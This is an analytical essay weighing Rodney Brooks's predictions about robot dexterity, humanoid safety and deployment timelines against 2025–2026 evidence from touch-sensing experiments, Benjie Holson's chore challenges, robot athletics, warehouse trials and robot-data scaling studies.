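Researchers have begun to build one. *FTP-1* (2026) describes a model trained on touch recordings from 26 sources and 21 different sensors. It then learned new tasks better, even with types of sensor that were not in its training data. However, its developers say their data is limited in amount and variety, and the model does not yet use touch to control force from moment to moment.

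Some skills may not require a large collection of touch data. The model by Yang and colleagues had no general training in how to act on touch, yet it averaged 77.5% in the simulated tests, against 66.7% for FTP-1. On the real robot, it led by only seven successes in 80 attempts, which could easily be chance. The model also relied on an earlier program that had learned to interpret touch images, so someone still had to collect touch data.

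Letting operators feel what the robot touches is harder. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a robot hand sits about ten centimetres from the operator's hand and copies its movements. The robot's fingers and palm record touch. Brooks first wrote that the device also stimulated the operator's fingertips, but after asking Agrawal, he corrected this to say that the operator feels only the forces at the joints.

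### Skill without feeling

Some robots handle objects well without touch, which suggests that cameras can be enough. The ordinary π0.5, without touch sensing, lifted a simulated bottle 92% of the time, leaving little room for touch to improve the result. Towel-folding robots provide less formal evidence. In January 2026, Brooks acknowledged that robots with suction grippers, which have soft cups, might be able to learn from visual data alone.

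A soft hand can do something similar. Oliver says his group's robot hands perform dexterous movements for long periods without any sensing, because the material yields to the object. His evidence is dozens of videos from a research laboratory rather than a company, but they don't show how often the hands succeed. He agrees with Brooks that robots will eventually need sensing, and with Brooks's overall argument about humanoids.

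A more interesting reply to Brooks is that people can work skillfully through remote machines by sight. Surgeons have operated through robotic instruments for years with little or no feeling returned to their hands, and they judge how hard they are pulling by watching the tissue and thread. Similarly, in every good teleoperated demonstration without touch feedback, the operator did the job from the camera images, so those images must contain enough information for someone who knows how to use it.

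But the operator has handled objects all their life. They can see a cloth tighten and know roughly how the pull would feel, while a network trained only on videos has no such experience. Skilled remote operation therefore shows that a robot may not need touch while it works, but not that it could have learned the skill without touch.

Company demonstrations are even weaker evidence. In 2024 Tesla's humanoid Optimus caught a tennis ball in the air, but a person off-screen was guiding it, according to Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers*. The catch is evidence of the robot's hardware and the operator's skill, not of what Optimus had learned. Brooks complains that humanoid companies publish videos of robots handling things by themselves, yet use teleoperation whenever they demonstrate this in person.

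### A reaction or a plan?

Brooks next argues that robots learn the wrong thing. They learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing the current action from the current sensor readings. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Someone lighting a match knows they have to grasp, turn and strike it. If it slips, they change their grip and continue with the same plan. He suggests that a robot may need to learn both how to plan such subtasks and how to alter them in response to touch along the way.

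Brooks bases this on his own experience and Johansson's later research on how people link the phases of a manual task. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a machine has to work the same way. A policy could behave as if it had a plan without storing one separately, because seeing a match held between the fingers might be enough to prompt the next step.

Today's models also do more than react. An action chunk commits the robot to a short stretch of movement, and Physical Intelligence designed π0.5 to describe the next subtask in text before it generates the movements. Chunks still fall short of what Brooks wants, because the model doesn't adjust the movements in response to touch while the robot carries out a chunk. Shorter chunks would let touch affect the movements more often, but only if the computer could generate the chunks fast enough.

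Yang and colleagues have some evidence that foresight helps. During training, their model also had to predict the robot's touch signals at ten moments over the next 50 steps, which raised average success from 68.8% to 74.3%. Predicting only the last of those moments brought no improvement, so the gain came from learning how contact develops. But when the robot had to predict touch first and choose its movements from that prediction, success fell to 67.3% and decisions took more than twice as long. These tasks were short, though, and explicit foresight may still help in longer ones.

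FTP-1 shows a different kind of foresight. Yang and colleagues observed that it often probes an object before committing to a movement, as a person does when feeling for a socket behind a desk. They did not program probing as a separate stage, and they attribute it to training on a large amount of touch data. They counted successes but not probes, so this is only an informal observation. Still, it suggests that a policy can learn at least simple strategies of the sort Brooks thinks it lacks.

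### Who prepares the input?

His third argument is against the idea that a big enough network can learn anything from raw data. In 2019, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods that depend on human knowledge. Brooks replies that the most famous successes depended heavily on people choosing the form in which the network received its data.

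- **Speech.** Programs cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and measure the strength of different frequencies in each. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of the signal a listener needs.
- **Images.** The networks that transformed image labelling look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so they recognise a cat in any corner. The design goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
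- **Text.** Language models receive words and parts of words, about 50,000 of them for English. The model turns each one into a long list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3.

Brooks argues that nobody has prepared touch data in this way because nobody fully understands what touch consists of. He concludes that teaching dexterity without that understanding is "probably dumb" and an expensive mistake.

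Brooks's argument is strongest for speech. It is weaker for text, since by his own account software learns from data both how to divide up the words and which numbers to assign them. Image networks also rely less than they used to on designs borrowed from biology. Many newer ones cut the picture into square patches and learn how the patches relate.

The touch experiments test his idea more directly. Yang and colleagues used an existing program called T3 to convert each touch image into 197 pieces of information, one for the whole image and one for each patch in a 14-by-14 grid. They then tried other ways of preparing the input on the same four simulated tasks.

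| What the model received | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| No touch | 39.0 |
| Only T3's summary of the whole image | 57.5 |
| Touch images prepared by a program made for ordinary pictures | 67.8 |
| All of T3's output, with T3 retrained on the task | 70.5 |
| All of T3's output, with T3 left unchanged | 74.3 |

Brooks is right that the way touch data is prepared matters, because the same sensors gave very different results with different preparation. But T3 learned how to prepare the input from touch data, and was not modelled on the nerves of the hand. Even a program made for ordinary pictures achieved most of the improvement, though it scored only 73% on the tube task, compared with 100% for T3. Engineers may therefore be able to develop a good way of representing touch without first understanding human touch.

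One of Brooks's readers raised a broader objection, that enough video might make a robot dexterous without touch, just as text alone made language models fluent although sceptics had thought that words need a link to the world. Brooks admits in the essay that the success of language models surprised him for this reason, so he ought to take the possibility seriously. The reader also gave the best answer to the objection, that the internet already held an enormous amount of text but nothing comparable exists for dexterity.

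By January 2026 Brooks was less sure that learning might be the wrong approach, writing that his argument for this "may not hold up". He said he was confident, at least for the next ten years, that robots were being trained on the wrong data and taught the wrong thing. That confidence is easier to justify for the data than for what robots are taught, where the evidence is thinner than he suggests.

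### "Apps with legs and arms"

In the same post, Brooks complained that current training loses embodiment and reduces robots to "just apps with legs and arms", like characters in a video game. A game character has no real weight, and nothing pushes back when it touches a wall.

A robot wiping a whiteboard shows what he means. Models of this kind usually output target joint positions, and the motors move the joints toward them. If the target is slightly behind the board's surface, the hand presses on the board. How hard it presses depends on the arm's stiffness and the board's exact position, and the model may have no information about either. A person would press a little harder where the ink didn't come off.

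Practice in simulation can make this worse. Scientific American explains that a robot can do a task easily in a simulator but fail in reality because the simulator gets friction, soft materials and other details wrong. These are largely the forces that Brooks says training ignores.

Touch restores some of what is missing. The real robot wiped the board successfully 85% of the time with touch and 45% without. But touch doesn't give the robot full control of force, and even with it, the robot inserted the USB plug in only six of 20 attempts.

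### What would prove him wrong by 2036?

Brooks predicts that robot hands in real use will still be "pathetic" beyond 2036, but in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* he adds that none of these predictions covers what happens after the ten years are over. In January he also allowed that dexterity may improve "markedly" by 2036 and still be pathetic. He expects much of the progress to come from special-purpose grippers for things like fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts.

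This makes the prediction hard to disprove, because robots could improve a great deal without contradicting it. Brooks made a more exact claim in the essay, that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He based this on his ten-year rule for robots, since he thought no laboratory had yet demonstrated any real dexterity. One profitable deployment of humanoids doing simple work with their hands before the end of September 2035 would prove him wrong.

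The touch experiments don't refute that forecast, because the robot practised each task before the test, and inserting tubes requires much less than handling whatever turns up. But they weaken one of the reasons for it, Brooks's complaint that companies are collecting the wrong data. In 2025 he saw promising work on touch mainly in universities, while the best-known companies were relying on cameras. A year later, SimpleTouch listed eight of its ten researchers as affiliated with Amap, part of the Chinese company Alibaba. If others in industry follow, his complaint could be out of date well before 2036.

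"Pathetic" also needs a measure. A fair one would be how long a robot that had never practised with matches took to remove one from a matchbox and light it. If it took half a minute, it would be about as good as a woman who couldn't feel her fingertips.

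## What can robots do now, in tests and at work?

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which Holson wrote in September 2025, set robots 15 tests, all ordinary chores, whereas lighting a match would test only one skill. Holson, Brooks's former colleague at Robust AI, now works at OpenAI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in 2025, had disappointed him because they featured kickboxing, and he thought people wanted robots that did their chores.

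Holson filmed himself doing each task. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the same task without an operator, in one uncut video at normal speed, and in no more than ten times Holson's time. A single success was enough, so the contest shows which tasks robots can do but gives little evidence of how reliably they can do them.

### Fifteen chores

Holson chose tasks he thought the usual methods would fail at. To get through a self-closing door that opens towards it, a robot has to twist the handle hard, pull along the door's arc and then keep the door from shutting on it. To spread peanut butter, it has to hold a knife firmly enough to scoop. In another task, Holson wanted to drop a bunch of keys into the robot's hand and have it use the right one without putting the keys down.

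By January 2026, robots had done 12 of the 15.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
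| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: nobody |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence did ten of these tasks within about three and a half months of the challenge. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned its latest model on recordings of each task, usually less than nine hours per task. The sock task took 176 successful demonstrations. The robot also peeled an orange, but the company did not count it because using a tool broke the rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 tasks, presumably counting the orange.

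On average, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all tasks, according to Understanding AI. The company says that the robots were often inconsistent and that it did not do everything it could to raise the success rate.

The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. This model completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way through them on average, so a few hours of demonstrations were enough only for a network that had already learned from other robot tasks. This is good evidence that some physical skill carries over from one job to another, and it counts against Brooks's expectation that each machine will do one job. But each new chore still required its own demonstrations and fine-tuning, so the robot could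 not have done an eleventh on request.

The result also weakens Brooks's argument about touch. Holson had assumed that the peanut butter and key tasks would require force sensing or many-fingered hands. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes his admission that he was "wrong on all those counts", since the company used only cameras and two-fingered grippers. A camera on the wrist can see the rubber fingertips bend and the bread squash under the knife, and the model can learn to judge force from that. Touch sensing might well improve on the 52% success rate, as it raised success rates in the SimpleTouch experiments, but it is no longer plausible that robots cannot do such tasks at all with cameras alone.

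Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He says each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data.

### The harder list

In January 2026, Holson set 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching an egg, hammering in a nail, making a bed, opening a granola bar, and sorting a hand of cards without showing it to an opponent. Others require working with a person, such as carrying a coffee table through a door together. He thought robots had "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Brooks's goal is the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces.

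Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of these tasks by early September, more than seven months later. Robots had done most of the first list in about three months. The difference suggests Holson had found real limits this time, though seven months is a short time and companies may have been working on other things.

Meanwhile a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, returned to the first list. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), its robot peeled an orange without a tool 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with one. It also turned the sock inside out 30% faster, after 32% fewer examples. These are reports of a company's own success, but if they are right, only the dress shirt, the self-closing push door and the stricter version of the key task remain to be done.

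### Longer chores and unfamiliar homes

Most of the tasks on both lists take a person a few minutes at most. The longest is putting on a duvet cover, for which Holson allows a robot 46 minutes, ten times his own time. A robot that looks after a home has to do many such things in a row, and its chance of success falls with every step. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, then for *n* steps

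chance of finishing = *p*^*n*.

A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would finish a 20-step chore only 67% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at 99.7% of its steps. If the robot could notice a failure and retry each step once, with the same 98% chance of success, both attempts at a step would fail only once in 2,500 times, and it would finish the chore 99% of the time.

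This calculation shows why the roboticist Jonathan Roberts calls error recovery the hardest part. His examples in *Beyond Spectacle*, from the 2026 Beijing games, include a package that shifts, an object slightly out of reach, and a cable at the wrong angle. People correct for these almost without noticing, but a robot first has to detect that something has gone wrong. It also can't retry after some mistakes, such as dropping an egg.

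Robots fail more often in unfamiliar rooms. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its earlier model, π0.5, on tasks such as cleaning a kitchen or tidying a bedroom in homes not in its training data. It succeeded roughly 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the task, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025). The company wanted a success rate of 98% to 99% before selling to consumers. This test comes closest of these to testing for embodied general intelligence because it includes places the robot has not seen, but the company chose the tasks and reported its own scores.

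### Faster than Usain Bolt

Robots have improved much faster at sport. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2026, brought together 666 teams and 2,056 robots, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and it reports these gains in a single year:

| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
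| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m |

The fastest sprinter was Tiangong Ultra, a model made by the Beijing company X-Humanoid. It ran the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds on 25 August and in 8.64 the next day, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several runners, including the winner, had trouble stopping and crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers.

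The relay shows how narrow this skill is. The only team to complete the 4 × 100 metres, also from X-Humanoid, won in 4 minutes 11 seconds, while four runs at Tiangong Ultra's best speed would take about 35 seconds. A team member told Global Times that handing over the baton was one of the biggest difficulties, partly because robots that only followed preset paths at high speed could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide.

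Running and dancing are easier to train than handling objects, partly because the surroundings hardly change. Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything". Engineers know the robot's weight and joints, and a hard floor is easy to model. But a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a robot picks them up.

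A simulator can therefore supply most of the practice. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids learn to walk in simulation before the skill is transferred to the real robot. In a simulator, a robot can practise thousands of times faster than a person could in the physical world. A sprint is also easy to score automatically, by speed and by whether the robot stayed upright. For a robot to practise folding this way, the simulator would have to predict how a crumpled shirt moves when a finger pulls one sleeve, and somebody would have to define a good fold.

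The computer scientist Karen Liu gives a further reason in Nature Portfolio's report *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026; roughly, "Even Bolt cannot stop these robots, but they still cannot hammer nails"). A robot doing a backflip follows a preset path, and the force it must produce at every millisecond is known in advance, so it does not have to "think". Robots are also very efficient at turning energy into acceleration. With tools, they have trouble getting enough contact between the gripper and the handle to apply force.

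Scientific American reports that one humanoid in Beijing played tennis against a person and anticipated unpredictable moves. This is stronger evidence of intelligence than the sprint, because the ball did not go to the same place each time.

The games also included chores such as making a bed and sorting books, and robots that worked by themselves scored higher than those with remote operators. Robots had trouble hammering a nail into a board, one of Holson's unsolved tasks, even when a team member wearing gloves controlled every movement. Those operators presumably knew how to use a hammer, so the problem was probably the robots' hands or what the operators could see and feel through the robots, which a better model would not fix. A robot that learns by imitation also needs good demonstrations, which people cannot give if they are unable to do the task through its body.

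### Robots with jobs

Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the real measure of progress is whether humanoids work for hours by themselves in warehouses and factories and produce economic value. Applying that measure requires knowing how long the robots work, how much they get done and how often people help them. Companies publish these figures selectively, and outside observers have supplied only a few.

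In May 2026, a reporter from Understanding AI visited a pharmaceutical warehouse in China where a robot from the Chinese company Galbot took boxes off a shelf, one at a time, and put them in a chute for delivery workers. The robot took about 40 seconds per item, or about 90 items an hour. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse added.

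The retraining matters more than the speed. A slow robot can still be worth having if it works all night. But if engineers have to prepare it for every new box, it has not learned to pick up boxes in general, and their time is part of its cost. Understanding AI adds that conventional machines already do most of the single tasks that would justify so much effort. That leaves general-purpose robots with many small jobs, none of which is worth months of preparation.

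Physical Intelligence's partners have better figures. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a laundry robot from Weave Robotics worked on its own 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners. With another partner, Ultra Robotics, Physical Intelligence's model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. Both figures come from the company, and neither job requires legs.

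If 92% refers to working time, people had to help for about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One person could look after several such robots, but if six robots needed help at random moments, two or more would need it at once about 8% of the time. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner who says that its latest model means "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so the robots still had such a team. As with Waymo in the power cut, this arrangement works well unless all the machines run into trouble at the same time.

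Brooks expects robots to take at least ten years to get from a laboratory demonstration to 99.9% success, and ten more for each additional nine of reliability. A robot that calls a remote worker when it is stuck can start work long before then, so early deployments are more likely than his timeline suggests. But they are weaker evidence of intelligence than if the robots worked alone, because the staff solve some of the problems.

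Public reports on humanoids in factories mostly list the jobs they do. Scientific American reported in late 2025 that Agility Robotics' Digit was carrying containers in warehouses, that Figure's robots were working on assembly lines, and that Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTECH, could lift and carry loads on production lines. The article gives no operating hours or failure rates. Brooks gives the operating hours for an older machine, a Sawyer, which was one of the upper-body robots that Rethink Robotics sold to factories. It had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous use, when a plant in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. Sawyer was far less versatile than the new humanoids are meant to be, but its owners evidently found it worth running.

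Robots are further behind in homes. Fung (2026) points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot can yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish, including carrying the basket, sorting the clothes, loading the machine, hanging things up, folding and ironing. Cost is also an obstacle. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, sells a basic humanoid for less than $5,000, but more advanced models cost over $100,000, according to Nature Portfolio.

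### Brooks's list, nine months later

In January 2026 Brooks listed what someone would have to overlook to believe the promises made by the chief executives of many humanoid robot companies. Some of his points are about the promises and the rest are about the robots. Several of the points about the robots need revising.

| Brooks's claim about humanoids | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| They have shown no practical work | No, if carrying containers in a warehouse counts |
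| They grasp things painfully slowly | Yes for new tasks, less clearly for practised ones |
| No hand can grasp things the robot cannot see, or handle several small objects at once | Yes |
| When they handle objects in front of an audience, a person is operating them | No longer true of all |
| They cannot get up after a fall | Probably not for all |
| Their batteries last minutes, not hours | Unclear |
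| They cannot recharge themselves | No, if changing a battery counts |
| They are unsafe to be near while walking | Yes for full-sized robots |
| They cannot physically support a frail person | Yes |

Two of these claims were out of date when Brooks published them. By then, the Scientific American article that describes Digit's work had also reported that Walker S2 can change its own battery. Changing a battery is not strictly recharging, but it solves the same problem more quickly and makes battery life less important. However, Brooks was writing about many companies, and one robot getting around a limitation does not mean the others have.

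The evidence that humanoids can get up by themselves after a fall is indirect. Biswas told AIhub that those at RoboCup, an international robot football competition, fall less than they did and no longer need people to follow them around, which suggests that they can get up unaided after at least some falls. A fall can also damage a robot too badly for it to get up, as with the sprinters carried on stretchers.

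A humanoid from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record, according to AP's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Even if it ran on a single charge, that would still be a battery life of "minutes", but running uses much more power than standing at a bench.

The claims that have held up best concern hands and contact with people. Physical Intelligence did its ten chores with simple grippers, so the chores don't show whether a robot hand can sort through a pocket. Nobody has announced success at sorting the cards. Helping a frail person out of bed involves both problems, because the robot must be strong enough to hold an adult, sensitive enough not to hurt them, and certain not to fall on them.

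### What happens when a robot falls

A humanoid on two legs stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. The energy it can release in a fall is at most

*E* = *mgh*,

where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres has 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 618 joules. That equals a 10 kg sack dropped from more than six metres. The real figure is a little lower, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still some centimetres up.

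An exact copy half as tall, wide and deep would weigh an eighth as much, 8.75 kg. Its centre of mass would be at 0.45 metres, so its fall would release about 39 joules, the same as the sack dropped from 40 centimetres. Doubling the robot's dimensions therefore multiplies the energy of its fall by 16, because its mass is eight times as great and its centre of mass is twice as high.

In his essay on dexterity, Brooks argues that a robot twice as big needs eight times the energy, because mass grows with the cube of size. He is thinking mainly about the legs. When a robot starts to topple, its motors pump energy into its legs to recover, and if it falls anyway, the legs may hit someone at speed. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so a factor of eight is right if the bigger robot's legs move at the same speed as the smaller one's. It is too low for the fall itself, because a taller robot falls further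 and lands faster.

In January Brooks described the danger as roughly "cubicly proportional to the weight of the robot". This is probably a slip, since weight grows with the cube of size. Taken literally, it would make a robot twice as big 512 times as dangerous. That figure overstates the danger, while the factor of eight understates it, but his practical point holds either way. Someone who has stood safely beside a half-size humanoid has learned very little about the danger of a full-size one. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks.

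A 70 kg robot running at Tiangong Ultra's average speed would have about 4,700 joules of kinetic energy, more than seven times the energy of the standing fall, which explains the padded barrier.

Brooks thinks many manufacturers are making their robots lighter for this reason. But a light robot cannot carry much or steady an adult who stumbles, which rules out much of the care work its makers advertise. Chris Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, hopes to build light, soft machines that could look after people without hurting them. Softness would make bumps less harmful, but it would not by itself make a robot strong enough to lift anyone.

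Switching the robot off may not help either. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. Rethink's robots had a milder version of this problem, because a heavy arm could drop onto a person underneath. The company solved it with a circuit that used current from the moving motors as a brake. Brooks says something similar might be possible for a whole falling body, but nobody has invented it yet. Aya Durbin, who leads development of the Atlas humanoid at Boston Dynamics, wants robots to go to the ground in a controlled way when something fails.

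The simplest way to prevent falls is to replace the legs with a wheeled base. Holson prefers this, and Biswas says a humanoid is rarely the best robot for a job today, partly because a stable base makes planning much easier. Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have wheels. A wheeled robot can still count as an embodied general intelligence, so the danger of falling is a reason to expect fewer walking robots near people, but only a weak reason to expect general intelligence to arrive later. The main loss would be the ability to climb stairs, which matters a good deal in a house but hardly at all in most warehouses.

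### A standard for machines that can fall over

Safety standards do not yet fully cover robots that must actively keep their balance. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, a notice about a proposed international standard, describes gaps in three existing ones. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial settings.

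ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is drafting a standard to fill this gap. The draft, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or anything else, and was still at the committee stage in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, a robot component maker that belongs to the working group. If the work stays on schedule, the standard will be ready around mid-2028. It will apply to factories and warehouses but not to homes.

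Brooks predicts that, unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism, walking humanoids will still be too unsafe to work close to people after 2036. The new standard could appear in 2028 without proving him wrong, because it might allow walking robots only where people keep their distance. He would be wrong if a full-size robot with legs of the present design passed a safety assessment for work within arm's reach of people.

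## Could more data or AI-run research bring it sooner?

Brooks's dates are based on robotics advancing at roughly its usual speed. Progress might be much faster if companies recorded far more data for robots to learn from, or if AI systems did most of the research.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. He takes the figure from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved their motors, and the largest such collection Goldberg knew of amounted to about one year. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT.

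He doesn't mean this as a forecast. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and his argument is about how long that will take.

The gap looks less hopeless when expressed as a number of robots. 100,000 years is 876 million hours, and a robot that runs 16 hours a day records 5,840 hours a year, so 150,000 robots would record that much in one year.

| Robots recording | Hours a year | Time to reach 876 million hours |
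|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.84 million | 150 years |
| 10,000 | 58.4 million | 15 years |
| 100,000 | 584 million | 1.5 years |

If every hour needed an operator paid $20, wages would total about $17.5 billion. Brooks wrote in 2025 that big technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on humanoid robots, so this would be affordable.

Nobody is collecting data nearly that fast. In November 2025, the startup Generalist claimed in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 every week. Five months later, *GEN-1* put the total at half a million hours, or about 57 years. That is far more than one year, but a steady 10,000 hours a week would have given roughly the same total, so collection had probably not sped up much. At that pace, the rest would take about 1,700 years. Much of the data comes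 from people wearing pincers fitted with sensors rather than from robots, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

One doubtful assumption in the comparison with language models is that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model does. A six-year-old has been awake for at most about 35,000 hours, and Generalist already has 14 times that many hours of data. Children have the advantages of feeling what they touch, choosing what to try next, and having brains shaped by evolution. But they show that the amount of experience needed depends on the learner, so a better method could shrink the gap without new data.

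Goldberg's figure also treats robots as if they learned everything from robot data. Models such as π0.5 also learn from ordinary pictures and text.

But some hours of robot data are more useful than others. Goldberg notes that industry has thousands of robots working around the clock, but most repeat one job with little variation. *Mind to Hand* (2025) predicted a robot model's errors well using a formula in which data loses value each time a model reuses it. More variety doesn't always help either. According to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model called OpenVLA improved when its developers removed one of its datasets.

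### Does more data make robots better?

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested whether video of people could make up for the lack of robot data. They gathered 20,854 hours of footage from head-worn cameras in homes, shops, factories and elsewhere. Software estimated the position of each wrist and finger, and converted the finger positions into movements of a robot hand with 22 controllable joints. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model to predict these movements, then fine-tuned it on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each of five tasks, including separating one card from a tightly stacked deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

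A model first trained on 1,000 hours of video scored an average of 0.30 out of 1 on these tasks. With 20,000 hours it scored 0.71, so each doubling of the hours added a little under 0.1. The score gives credit for partly finished work, so 0.71 does not mean that 71% of attempts succeeded.

The model's error in predicting people's hand movements fell just as regularly. For *D* hours of video, Zheng and colleagues give

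error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*).

The units must be a slip, because the formula as written gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours. It works if *D* is in thousands of hours, and the error then reaches zero at about three million hours. People are never perfectly predictable, so the improvement has to slow down before that point, which is far short of Goldberg's 876 million. Robots may be skilful by then and not need the remaining video, or video may stop helping while they are still clumsy. The line is consistent with both possibilities, and Zheng and colleagues sensibly don't extend it.

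Their result still counts against Goldberg's view that video is too imprecise to teach robots, because the estimates of finger positions helped even though they were noisy. It also counts against Brooks's view of video, since a many-fingered hand learned delicate work from recordings that included no touch data.

The robot did need some data of its own. When Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of recordings of people and four hours of recordings of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, the model could learn to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It scored 0.88 on folding the shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing bottles. Models failed if their training left out either the large video collection or the matched recordings.

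Generalist reports a similar pattern across 16 sets of tasks, and says that more general training also raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. Its best results, up to 99%, also required more than 550 hours of task-specific recordings. That fits poorly with the company's claim that robotics is "no longer limited by data".

Precise work may need far more. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated robot arm learn to push a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance *P* between them from 10 millimetres down to 4. They found that the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate follows

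log *N* = *m*/(*P* − *c*) + *n*,

where *m*, *n* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. As the clearance approaches the limit *c*, which was 2.35 millimetres here, the number grows without bound. The table gives the demonstrations their fitted constants imply, with logarithms to base 2, the base that makes sense of their published figures.

| Clearance | For 50% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|
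| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations well beyond the data sizes that Xu and colleagues mention, and each point behind the curve comes from a single training run, so 29 million is a rough estimate at best. But the curve's shape helps explain why robots can fold towels and still struggle with plugs.

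The limit also depends on the equipment. A wrist camera lowered it, as did better demonstrations. Collecting more data would therefore be a very inefficient way to teach this arm to insert a USB plug, while better sensing might make the task possible. This agrees with the results of the touch experiments.

### Simulators, learned worlds and working robots

Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and four- and six-legged robots, and it then controlled real robots without further training. But Goldberg calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

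A learned world model might get around this. It is a network that predicts what will happen next, for example after a hand pushes a pillow, so nobody has to program the pillow's physics. A robot could practise in the simulated world these predictions create, or test a movement there before making it.

Brooks thinks these hopes are probably reasonable, but he ridicules one approach, which is to learn world models from agents that play video games. He points out that a game already contains a model of its world, with coded geometry and a small physics engine. He considers it "just wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars extracting that model with machine learning when one could read or license the source code.

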